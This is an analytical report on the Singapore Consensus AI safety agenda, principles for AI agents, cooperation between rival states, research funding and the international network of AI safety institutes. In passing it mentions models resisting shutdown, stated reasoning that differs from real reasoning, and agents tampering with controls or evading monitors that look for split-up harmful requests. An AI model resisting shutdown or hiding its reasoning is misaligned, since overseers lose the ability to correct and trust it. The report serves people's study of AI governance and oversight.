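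In development, the aim is to make a model less useful to attackers but still useful to network defenders, who often need the same knowledge. Filtering the training data might help, but the strongest result so far is in biology, and researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering works for. Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can also deliberately retrain it to be harmful, to see what attackers could do with it. According to Bengio and colleagues, few developers do this.

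The entry on cyber misuse in the note for officials cites no research from the control chapter, which is odd because monitoring is an obvious defence. Someone can divide a harmful job into requests that each look innocent, so monitors have to look for patterns across many requests and, increasingly, across many agents. Monitoring has had some success. Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models.

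Resilience research covers attacks that get past other defences. The 2026 edition reports that scientists broadly expected the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to spread, partly through open-weight models, and cause disruption within months. It therefore calls for AI tools that favour defenders and for faster ways to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, since finding weaknesses doesn't help until someone fixes them. It also asks companies and countries to share reports of serious incidents. Singapore's prime minister proposed an international pilot for this in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

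Fewer of these layers work for open-weight models. If an attacker runs one on a private computer, the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. That leaves testing before release, protections inside the model and resilience. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, safety depends more on resilience, which is a better argument for the fourth area than the general rise in incidents.

### Ten principles for AI agents

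The companion report on AI agents collects what companies and governments already do or recommend, whereas the 2026 main text lists what researchers should find out. Bengio and colleagues group the practices under ten principles and divide responsibility for them among the company that builds an agent, the organisation that uses it, and the cloud provider that hosts it. They do not grade each principle, but their evidence gives a rough idea of how mature each one is.

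| Principle | What it requires | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs | Mature: American, Chinese and Singaporean guidance agrees, and leading companies already run agents in isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and on whose authority | Fairly mature: cloud providers offer identity services for agents, but agents that exist only briefly are hard to track |
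| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did | Fairly mature: logging is familiar, though the logs themselves need protection |
| Validated deployment | Tests before release match the agent's independence and setting | Developing: fixed tests miss much of what agents do in open-ended settings |
| Adversarial resilience | An agent withstands attacks, detects them and recovers | Developing: defences that stop known attacks can fail against new ones |
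| Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents do not spread or amplify failures | Immature: much of the work still consists of mapping the risks |
| Runtime assurance | An agent in use still behaves like the one that passed the tests | Developing: monitoring exists, but agents that learn from experience are a moving target |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and it cannot tamper with the controls | Mixed: there is wide agreement on stopping agents, but undoing their actions is harder |
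| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted | Mixed: regulators have long asked for explanations, but a model's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions at set points, according to the risk | Mixed: approval steps are common, but users tire of them |

The most mature principles come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have been restricting access and keeping logs for decades. One example is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Anthropic restricts both the files its coding agent can change and the networks it can reach, because an agent with free access to either could use it to get around the limits on the other. OpenAI turns off network access for its coding agent by default.

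Even this principle depends on the user's cooperation. People can install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on their own computers with all their permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent then controls the whole machine. The agent's developers cannot prevent this remotely.

Multi-agent stability is difficult because agents that are each safe alone can still fail as a group, for instance when an error grows as it passes from one agent to the next. Testing for this means running agents from several companies together, which commercial secrecy makes harder.

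The companion report treats it as a sign of convergence when several companies or governments independently arrive at the same practice. This is good evidence that the practice is feasible and that experts think it worthwhile, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm. For example, several major companies had settled on asking users to confirm important actions, but Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both warned that people grow used to the prompts and approve them without looking. Anthropic's data on real use are a little more encouraging. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently.

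The ten principles address agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or taken over. The largest gap, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is that the principles do not address an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues a goal that nobody should have given it. Some of the controls would still help, since a stop button that the agent cannot reach works whatever the agent's goal is. But a company could follow all ten principles without addressing the danger that worries many safety researchers most.

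### Whether a funder could choose between two projects

Despite the word "priorities" in its title, the 2025 edition does not rank research by importance, and the numbering of its three areas does not indicate an order. The areas are broad enough to include nearly every active line of technical safety research, and most topics end with suggestions for further work. The contributors could not have ranked research on loss of control against research on cyberattacks without agreeing on how likely each danger is. The 2025 edition quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely.

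The 2026 edition comes closer to ranking the research. It highlights misuse, open-weight models and AI that resists oversight in its executive summary, and its note for officials lists the directions that "experts judge most urgent". It also gives a few timescales; for example, better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months. Still, according to the conclusion, the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research, and the directions within each policy area are not listed in order of importance.

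The doubts the drafters expressed in 2026 give funders reasons to hesitate before prioritizing some research. The drafters wrote that it was unclear how much practical value the detailed study of a model's internal workings adds to simpler methods. They also warned that research on overseeing highly capable systems could help companies build systems that people cannot monitor, and cautioned against presenting such work as safety research when it has no net benefit for safety.

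The 2026 edition drops the 2025 edition's sections on models with deliberately planted flaws and on corrigibility, which means designing an agent so that it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. Both omissions are surprising, and the drafters do not explain them. In 2025 the drafters called the work on planted flaws important and cited a survey that found too little of it. The new edition cites growing evidence that models sometimes resist shutdown, which makes corrigibility more pressing. The companion report's principle of interruptibility covers stopping an agent from outside, but not designing one that has no reason to resist.

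Neither edition has a section on military uses of AI, although the 2026 edition asks for tests of whether vision models could help people misuse drones. More important for a funder, the drafters do not estimate what any project would cost, how long it would take or how likely it is to succeed. They also seldom indicate how much work is already under way. An exception is research on AI's effects on society, which the 2026 edition calls "greatly under-emphasized". As an example of what such research can do, it cites researchers who studied posts on an online forum about ChatGPT and could see emotional dependence on the chatbot rising nearly six months before journalists reported it.

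For some decisions, this is enough. A foundation that wants to reduce AI-generated abuse images of children could reasonably conclude from the note for officials that helping companies adopt existing tools would do more good than another research grant. Choosing between filtering training data and making trained models forget dangerous knowledge is harder. Filtering has had better results so far, but that might be a reason to fund it or a reason to fund the method that still needs a breakthrough, and the 2026 edition recommends both. Choosing between harder tests of hacking ability and better screening of synthetic DNA orders is even more difficult. The Consensus presents both as urgent, and a funder would have to judge alone which danger is greater and which one the money would reduce more.

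## Choosing research that rivals can share, and getting it done

The Singapore Consensus gives more guidance on where rival companies and countries could start working together. It recommends areas of mutual interest, meaning safety research that competitors gain from sharing without giving up much competitive advantage. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. Others are ways of verifying claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, and evaluations. The list grew in 2026 to include shared incident reporting and common protocols for AI agents.

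### The case for sharing

The argument starts from the claim that an AI failure anywhere can harm people everywhere. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons. Accidents and misuse in one country can do damage in others, and a few notorious incidents can turn the public against a technology, as happened with nuclear energy, so careful developers suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. In both editions, the drafters go further and write that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur". That is too strong, because a company can win customers when a competitor's model fails embarrassingly, and a government may not mind a failure that hurts only a rival. The claim is most convincing for harms that nobody could contain, such as an engineered pandemic.

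The drafters then claim that some safety research gives its owner little competitive edge. In 2025, Song and colleagues defined areas of mutual interest as research that developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely. The 2026 definition is weaker, covering research on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside risk. A company might accept that sharing a result would do it no harm and still see no reason to share it.

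If both claims are true, rivals gain by sharing results they already have. But a company may still not pay for new research, since it can wait for a competitor to do the work and then read the published paper. This is a good argument for public funding, or for companies to share the cost.

Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for airlines' orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison holds in two ways. Travellers who become afraid of flying avoid both companies' aircraft, and knowing why a competitor's part failed helps an engineer prevent the same failure but does little to win the next order.

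The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Boeing and Airbus cannot sell an airliner until regulators certify it, and public investigators publish what they learn from crashes, so much of the sharing is not really voluntary. Most AI developers face nothing as strict. The two companies also come from allied countries. Some governments expect AI to give a rival a military advantage, but none expects that of a safer airliner.

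### Rating the risks of cooperation

The drafters support their claim that some research is safe to share by citing *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the first Singapore meeting. The citation is only partly independent support, because five of the paper's 22 authors contributed to the 2025 edition and Bucknall contributed to the next one. The paper is still the most detailed treatment of the question, and it concerns states rather than companies such as Boeing and Airbus.

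Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- **Faster progress everywhere.** Safety research can make AI more capable or easier to deploy, including in ways that are dangerous.
- **A gain for the rival.** The side that is behind may learn more from the work than the side that is ahead.
- **Leaked secrets.** To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks.
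- **Chances to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Research area | Faster progress everywhere | Gain for the rival | Leaked secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and the computers they run on | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
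| Protocols: agreed procedures, standards and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: methods of testing what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may suit rivals particularly well. They consider infrastructure and evaluations more challenging but do not advise states to avoid them, and they rate no risk above moderate. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they support them with examples.

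The ratings also cover only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits in each area for later research. A low rating therefore means that sharing something carries little risk, not that it is worth sharing. Protocols are rated least risky largely because writing one mostly involves codifying what everyone already knows. This protects secrets but also limits how much either side can learn. Protocols carry a political risk as well, because states sometimes push for international standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues accuse Chinese participants of doing this in telecommunications, but regard it as the exception.

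Shared infrastructure could bring larger benefits. Several states could pay for one computing cluster for safety research, much as European countries jointly fund the particle physics laboratory CERN. But big joint projects can be slow. ITER, a fusion reactor funded by rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, which would be a very long delay in AI.

### Two worked examples

If two rival states agree to declare how much computing power their largest training runs use, each needs a way to check the other's declaration, such as chips that record their own use or inspectors who count the chips in a data centre. Joint research on such methods is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable, because the aim is only to confirm a figure that one side has already declared.

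The main danger is that the checks reveal too much. Inspectors might learn about a building's security systems, and engineers might need to know a lot about each other's hardware. One possible answer is a device that works independently of the AI chip's design. A dishonest partner might also build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Working together also has an advantage, since a state has more reason to trust a device that its own engineers helped to design.

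The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent. It let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Methods of verifying the use of AI chips are much less developed and would have to withstand physical tampering by a government that wanted to cheat.

Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is much harder to share. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and those techniques also help anyone who wants a more capable model. For example, researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" made them significantly better at many tasks. A state that wants an AI hacker could also use a good hacking test to measure its progress. Designing the test may require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret,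 and running it jointly may give a rival access to the model.

Some evaluation research avoids most of these problems. Rivals could work together on testing for false or biased content, testing models in many languages, or finding out why test results are so often unreliable. They could also share the software that runs the tests while keeping the most sensitive test questions private.

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite Bucknall and colleagues when they list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation, although the paper puts evaluations among the harder ones. Singapore's government has continued to recommend evaluations. In September 2026 its senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as common ground between countries (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident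 reporting*).

### When safety research helps the other side

Sceptics object that nobody can keep safety research separate from the race to build better AI. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people prefer. This makes models both safer and more useful. A state that shared such a method to reduce a common danger would also help its rival build a better product.

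Bucknall and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the topic, so states can choose topics carefully instead of refusing to cooperate. States can limit verification to facts that all sides already know, and leave national security out of protocols. If a project would advance dangerous capabilities, a state may have reason not to pursue it even alone.

They also point out that rivals have shared safety technology under worse conditions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and a lower risk of accidental war benefited the United States even if it got nothing in return.

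The reply is convincing for the topics that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, but it leaves out much of what the Singapore drafters consider most urgent. That work includes harder tests of AI models' hacking ability and studies of how much AI helps a would-be biological attacker, the areas where states have the most to lose by sharing. Even a perfect method for counting chips would not show whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. Rivals can probably share a useful part of the agenda, but each will have to do much of the rest alone or with allies.

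### Who has paid for the work

Bucknall and colleagues call it coordination when parties endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration when they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus is an example of coordination, and its best-documented use was in further talks. TechNode Global reported that Singapore planned to make it the foundation of the ministerial roundtable that followed in May 2025. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's representatives described it as a shared research roadmap but announced no funding for it.

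The Alignment Project, which the British safety institute leads, comes closer to collaboration. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first backers included the Canadian safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian safety institute had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

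Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund chose 60 projects in eight countries, at an average of about £450,000 each. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems. In another, researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, so a fund for alignment research can also pay for work that may advance capabilities.

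The list of backers supports the Singapore argument as it applies to companies, but not as it applies to rival states. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both help to pay for research that either can use. The governments involved are Britain's, Canada's and Australia's, and the launch announcement described the coalition as "like-minded partners". The backers include no organisation from China or Singapore.

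The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later said on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Singapore has also funded related research of its own. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million per project over up to three years. Its four themes were the control of AI agents (including their alignment and safety), discrimination, copyright and social resilience. Only institutions based in Singapore could apply. In January 2026 the government promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than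 US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). Responsible AI is one of several priorities, along with more efficient systems and training more researchers, so the total gives little indication of how much will be spent on safety.

Joint research between governments has been more modest. The safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly studied whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine tasks (Singapore AISI, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, 2026). The topic fits the Singapore agenda well, but the two countries are not rivals.

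Two larger or more targeted efforts followed the 2026 edition. In October 2026 Britain committed £100 million to a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed as much as £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a private call for proposals, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It suggests that these countries could, among other roles, verify agreements as neutral parties, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues recommend. A neutral country might be able to inspect data centres that neither power would open to the other.

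### Why influence is hard to prove

Counting new projects on the topics in the Singapore Consensus would not show that it had any effect. The Consensus drew on the existing agendas of the British safety institute and leading AI companies, so when these organisations pay for alignment research, they may be carrying out plans they already had. The list of topics is also so broad that almost any grant for technical safety research would match something on it.

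Two grant calls predate the first Singapore meeting, so they cannot be results of it. AI Singapore announced its call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the meeting, and the British institute was already inviting researchers worldwide to apply for security grants in March (UK government, 2025).

The Alignment Project came after the Singapore Consensus, but its published documents give little sign that the Consensus influenced it. The launch announcement cites the International AI Safety Report. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and does not mention the Singapore Consensus. UK AISI's approach is also nearly the opposite of funding what a large group of researchers already agrees on. In a post introducing its agenda on the Alignment Forum,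 a website for safety researchers, it wrote that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

The 2026 edition recommends using AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own as guardrails for AI agents. The Alignment Project had already given a grant to LawZero, a nonprofit that is building roughly this kind of system, with one component that checks another's hypotheses and has as little agency as possible. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, advises the Alignment Project and sits on the Singapore committee. The simplest explanation for the match is that he has promoted the same idea in all three places, rather than that one influenced another.

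Better evidence would be a funding call that cited the Consensus, or a funder who said it had changed their plans. Neither the Alignment Project nor AI Singapore's call provides this. The Consensus may have influenced officials privately, especially in countries without an agenda of their own, but there is no good reason yet to credit it with any particular grant.

Singapore organised the 2026 meeting to drive investment in safety research so that it would keep pace with AI's capabilities, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. They expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means several hundred billion dollars. The Alignment Project's £27 million is far less than a thousandth of that, although the project is only one fund and the figure excludes what companies spend on safety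 internally.

A proper ratio of safety spending to capability spending would be more informative but is hard to calculate. Companies would have to publish what they spend, and someone would have to decide how to count work that serves both purposes, such as training models on human feedback. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the fund opened. After the fund had grown to £27 million, Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, still doubted that safety spending could keep up with the industry.

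## Keeping the safety institutes working together

The Singapore Consensus represents only its contributors' own views. Governments had their own technical channel, the institute network, which ten safety institutes and similar offices launched in November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit. Two years later the network still exists, but it and its British and American members have all dropped "safety" from their names.

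### A forum of ten members

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up safety institutes and an international network to link them, according to *The Paris Summit*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC. The members trace the network to that summit's Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. They first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By July 2026 no one had joined or left, and China was still not a member.

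In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members describe a forum for technical organisations and set out four areas of work:

- Research: they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: they plan to work towards common best practices, which may involve joint testing exercises.
- Guidance: they plan to develop shared approaches to problems such as interpreting test results.
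- Inclusion: they plan to share information and tools with countries in every region and at every level of development.

Each of the four includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network cannot force companies to hand over models or members to share results. Governments may act on joint findings under their own laws, but the mission statement does not require them to.

The American institute became the first chair. The members agreed in San Francisco to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risk, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). They wrote that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participant, repeated over time and reproducible. Three governments and three private funders promised more than $11 million for research on the dangers of AI-generated content, such as fraud and images of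 child abuse. The members also had results from a first joint test to discuss.

Donald Trump had won the American presidential election two weeks earlier. He had vowed to repeal the executive order that set the American institute's tasks (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the meeting that "safety is good for innovation", but she had only two months left in office.

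### Meeting after the mood changed

The network held its second meeting at the Paris summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Days earlier, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) had reported that the United States, which chaired the network, would not send its institute's technical staff to the summit.

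The directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists attendees from every member except Kenya. The United States took part, although its institute had changed its name and mission about six weeks earlier. Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, and the network released results from a third joint test, this time of AI agents.

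In the first week of December 2025, the American institute hosted a meeting in San Diego where the network confirmed its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December, while the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is dated 9 December. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. The announcement does not mention a chair, the position the United States held when the network launched.

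The members then planned to meet at the India summit in February 2026, and gathered in Seoul that July. By then they had finished their first best-practice guidance, which was written for outside organisations that evaluate AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by three members on questions the group had left open. The French institute, for example, advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

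Some members also cooperate in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants over two days, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

The network's meetings in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul took place alongside major machine learning conferences, which probably helped it survive. Technical staff had a reason to be in each city anyway, and, as with the Singapore Consensus, no government had to sign a leaders' declaration.

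### New names in London and Washington

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

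AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the technology industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the military and the security services. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) described the British institute's job more broadly in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute's later work supports his account, since it went on to lead the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control. The British change removed some social harms from the institute's focus but kept loss of control.

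Washington made a larger change, though at first it seemed likely to keep the word "safety". In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the final name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

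CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the task of making voluntary testing agreements with developers. But the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a focus that fits poorly with research on dangers not yet observed. Its international duties were now to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

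*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the survival of the institute's core mission. The centre's list of duties supports both accounts, because it keeps the institute's core work but directs it towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

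In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the institute's third name. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

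### Whether the network lost more than a word

Some people think that dropping "safety" from the network's name narrowed its job from understanding and reducing risks to measuring what models can do. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the digital policy project CADE, describes a change in mandate as well as name. Others think the members gave up a word that had become a liability in Washington, and in return kept the United States in the network and the technical work intact. The network's publications allow a rough comparison of the two views.

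| Area in the mission statement | Under the old name, November 2024 to July 2025 | Under the new name, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, with funding | Papers on open questions about how to evaluate AI |
| Testing | Three joint testing exercises | Agreed principles and a first best-practice guide for evaluators |
| Guidance | Six qualities that a risk assessment should have | Advice on reporting results, with the role of risk models left open |
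| Inclusion | Tests in several languages | A principle that evaluations should consider languages and cultures |

The strongest evidence of narrowing is in the row on guidance. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed whether evaluations should use risk models among the questions the members had not settled. A risk model here is a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. If a language model does well on a biology exam, for instance, a risk model would set out how that knowledge might help a novice make a pathogen and which steps would still stop the novice. Some participants had pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. But fifteen months before the paper, the same ten members had agreed to build a common basis for assessing risk.

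The vocabulary also changed. The 2024 mission statement mentions risks seven times, while the British announcement of the new name never uses the word and describes the network's value in terms of public trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities. The network's accounts of its work in 2026 also no longer mention the research on AI-generated content, which included ways to prevent models from producing harmful material. This omission matters more than the change in wording, because a press release is a poor guide to what technical staff do.

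Still, measurement had been central from the beginning. The first joint test, under the old name, covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, and whether a model makes things up when it should stick to a given text. None of these is a catastrophic danger, and the main lesson was how much small differences in method affect results. Dangerous abilities also remain on the agenda. The Canadian institute's paper of July 2026 argues for openness about evaluations but would withhold sensitive details of tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, which suggests that members expect to run such tests.

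The evidence that the name change kept the United States in the network is circumstantial. The United States hosted the meeting that confirmed the change, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the resulting agreement as a reflection of CAISI's own efforts. In the same month, February 2026, the United States declined to back the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. The administration's support for a document about AI evaluation but not one about AI safety fits the idea that the subject and the label mattered, though it does not prove it.

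It is hard to show that the United States would have left the network if "safety" had stayed in the network's name, though the new name may have made continued membership easier to defend at home. The United States had sent a representative to Vancouver while the network still used the word, and days before choosing the name CAISI, US officials had considered one that included it. The official announcements do not suggest that Washington demanded the network's name change.

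The claim that the network's work has narrowed is therefore right about the published agenda, but it exaggerates how broad the work was before. The network now concentrates on how to test well and says less about which dangers to test for or what to do about them.

### What the United States still brings

The United States has considerable influence on the technical content. The July 2026 guidance builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on evaluation practice. This also suits the American government, which wants to dominate international standards, because other countries' evaluators are more likely to adopt American methods if ten governments endorse them. NIST describes the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for American interests in the network.

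The American centre's leadership has been unstable in 2026. A director hired in April lost the job within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

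By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence. The halt in publication is the more immediate problem for the network, because members can compare methods and results only if each shares some. Having Britain as coordinator looks like a sensible precaution, whatever the reason for it.

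### How much of this Paris explains

The network's members agreed to run joint tests and develop common practices in November 2024, before the Paris summit, and the guidance they finished in 2026 carries out that plan. The network's survival after the summit therefore does not by itself make it a response to the summit. Its members also did not take on the stronger task that Tegmark wanted from governments, requiring companies to test their models before release.

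Since the Paris summit, Britain has taken on a defined role as the network's coordinator. In February 2026 it promised to lead work on detailed best-practice documents that year, and the first was ready by July. Outsiders can also now check a test against agreed principles for evaluation, which they couldn't do with only a general plan to cooperate. But the members present these changes as a way to keep up with the technology rather than to finish what the summit left undone, and their published plans suggest no other motive.

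The network might not have survived, because its most powerful member had turned against the language the other nine had used to describe their purpose. Keeping that member involved preserved a channel of communication that would have been hard to rebuild. But it did not bring governments closer to deciding together when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, a task they had set themselves in Seoul. The next item on the network's agenda is best practice for evaluating AI agents.

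## Testing the same models together

The institute network has done much of its practical work through joint testing exercises, in which several safety institutes run the same evaluation on the same models and compare results. The members completed three between November 2024 and July 2025, and the institutes of Singapore and South Korea later ran another. The institutes were less interested in the models' scores than in why they could get different results when they thought they were following the same procedure.

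### Why two institutes get different scores

A tester makes many small decisions that can change a model's score, such as how to word the prompt, whether to include worked examples, and whether to ask the model to reason before it answers. The tester also chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the token limit, which caps how much text it can produce (a token is a word or part of one). If the limit is too low, the output may be cut off before the model reaches its answer. The company that hosts the model may also run a compressed version that performs worse than the original.

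Scoring methods can also make results differ. A program that looks for the final number in a page of reasoning can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. In tests that cover several languages, the translators' choices affect the results. An AI agent's score also depends on which tools it has, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and on whether they work.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran into several of these problems in a pilot exercise in October and November 2024, when they ran public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One test consisted of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the American team's test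 and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean team's. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to token limits and to the way their software extracted the answers. The same model's score in Singapore's test then rose to 96.2 per cent.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a reading test, in which some questions have no answer in the text, to show whether a model will make one up. The British team gave simple instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singapore team gave four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. No team had made a mistake this time, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is probably closer to the best the model can do.

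The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. They also acknowledged that the maths and reading tests, which they had chosen to practise working together, were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models.

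### Ten languages and an automated judge

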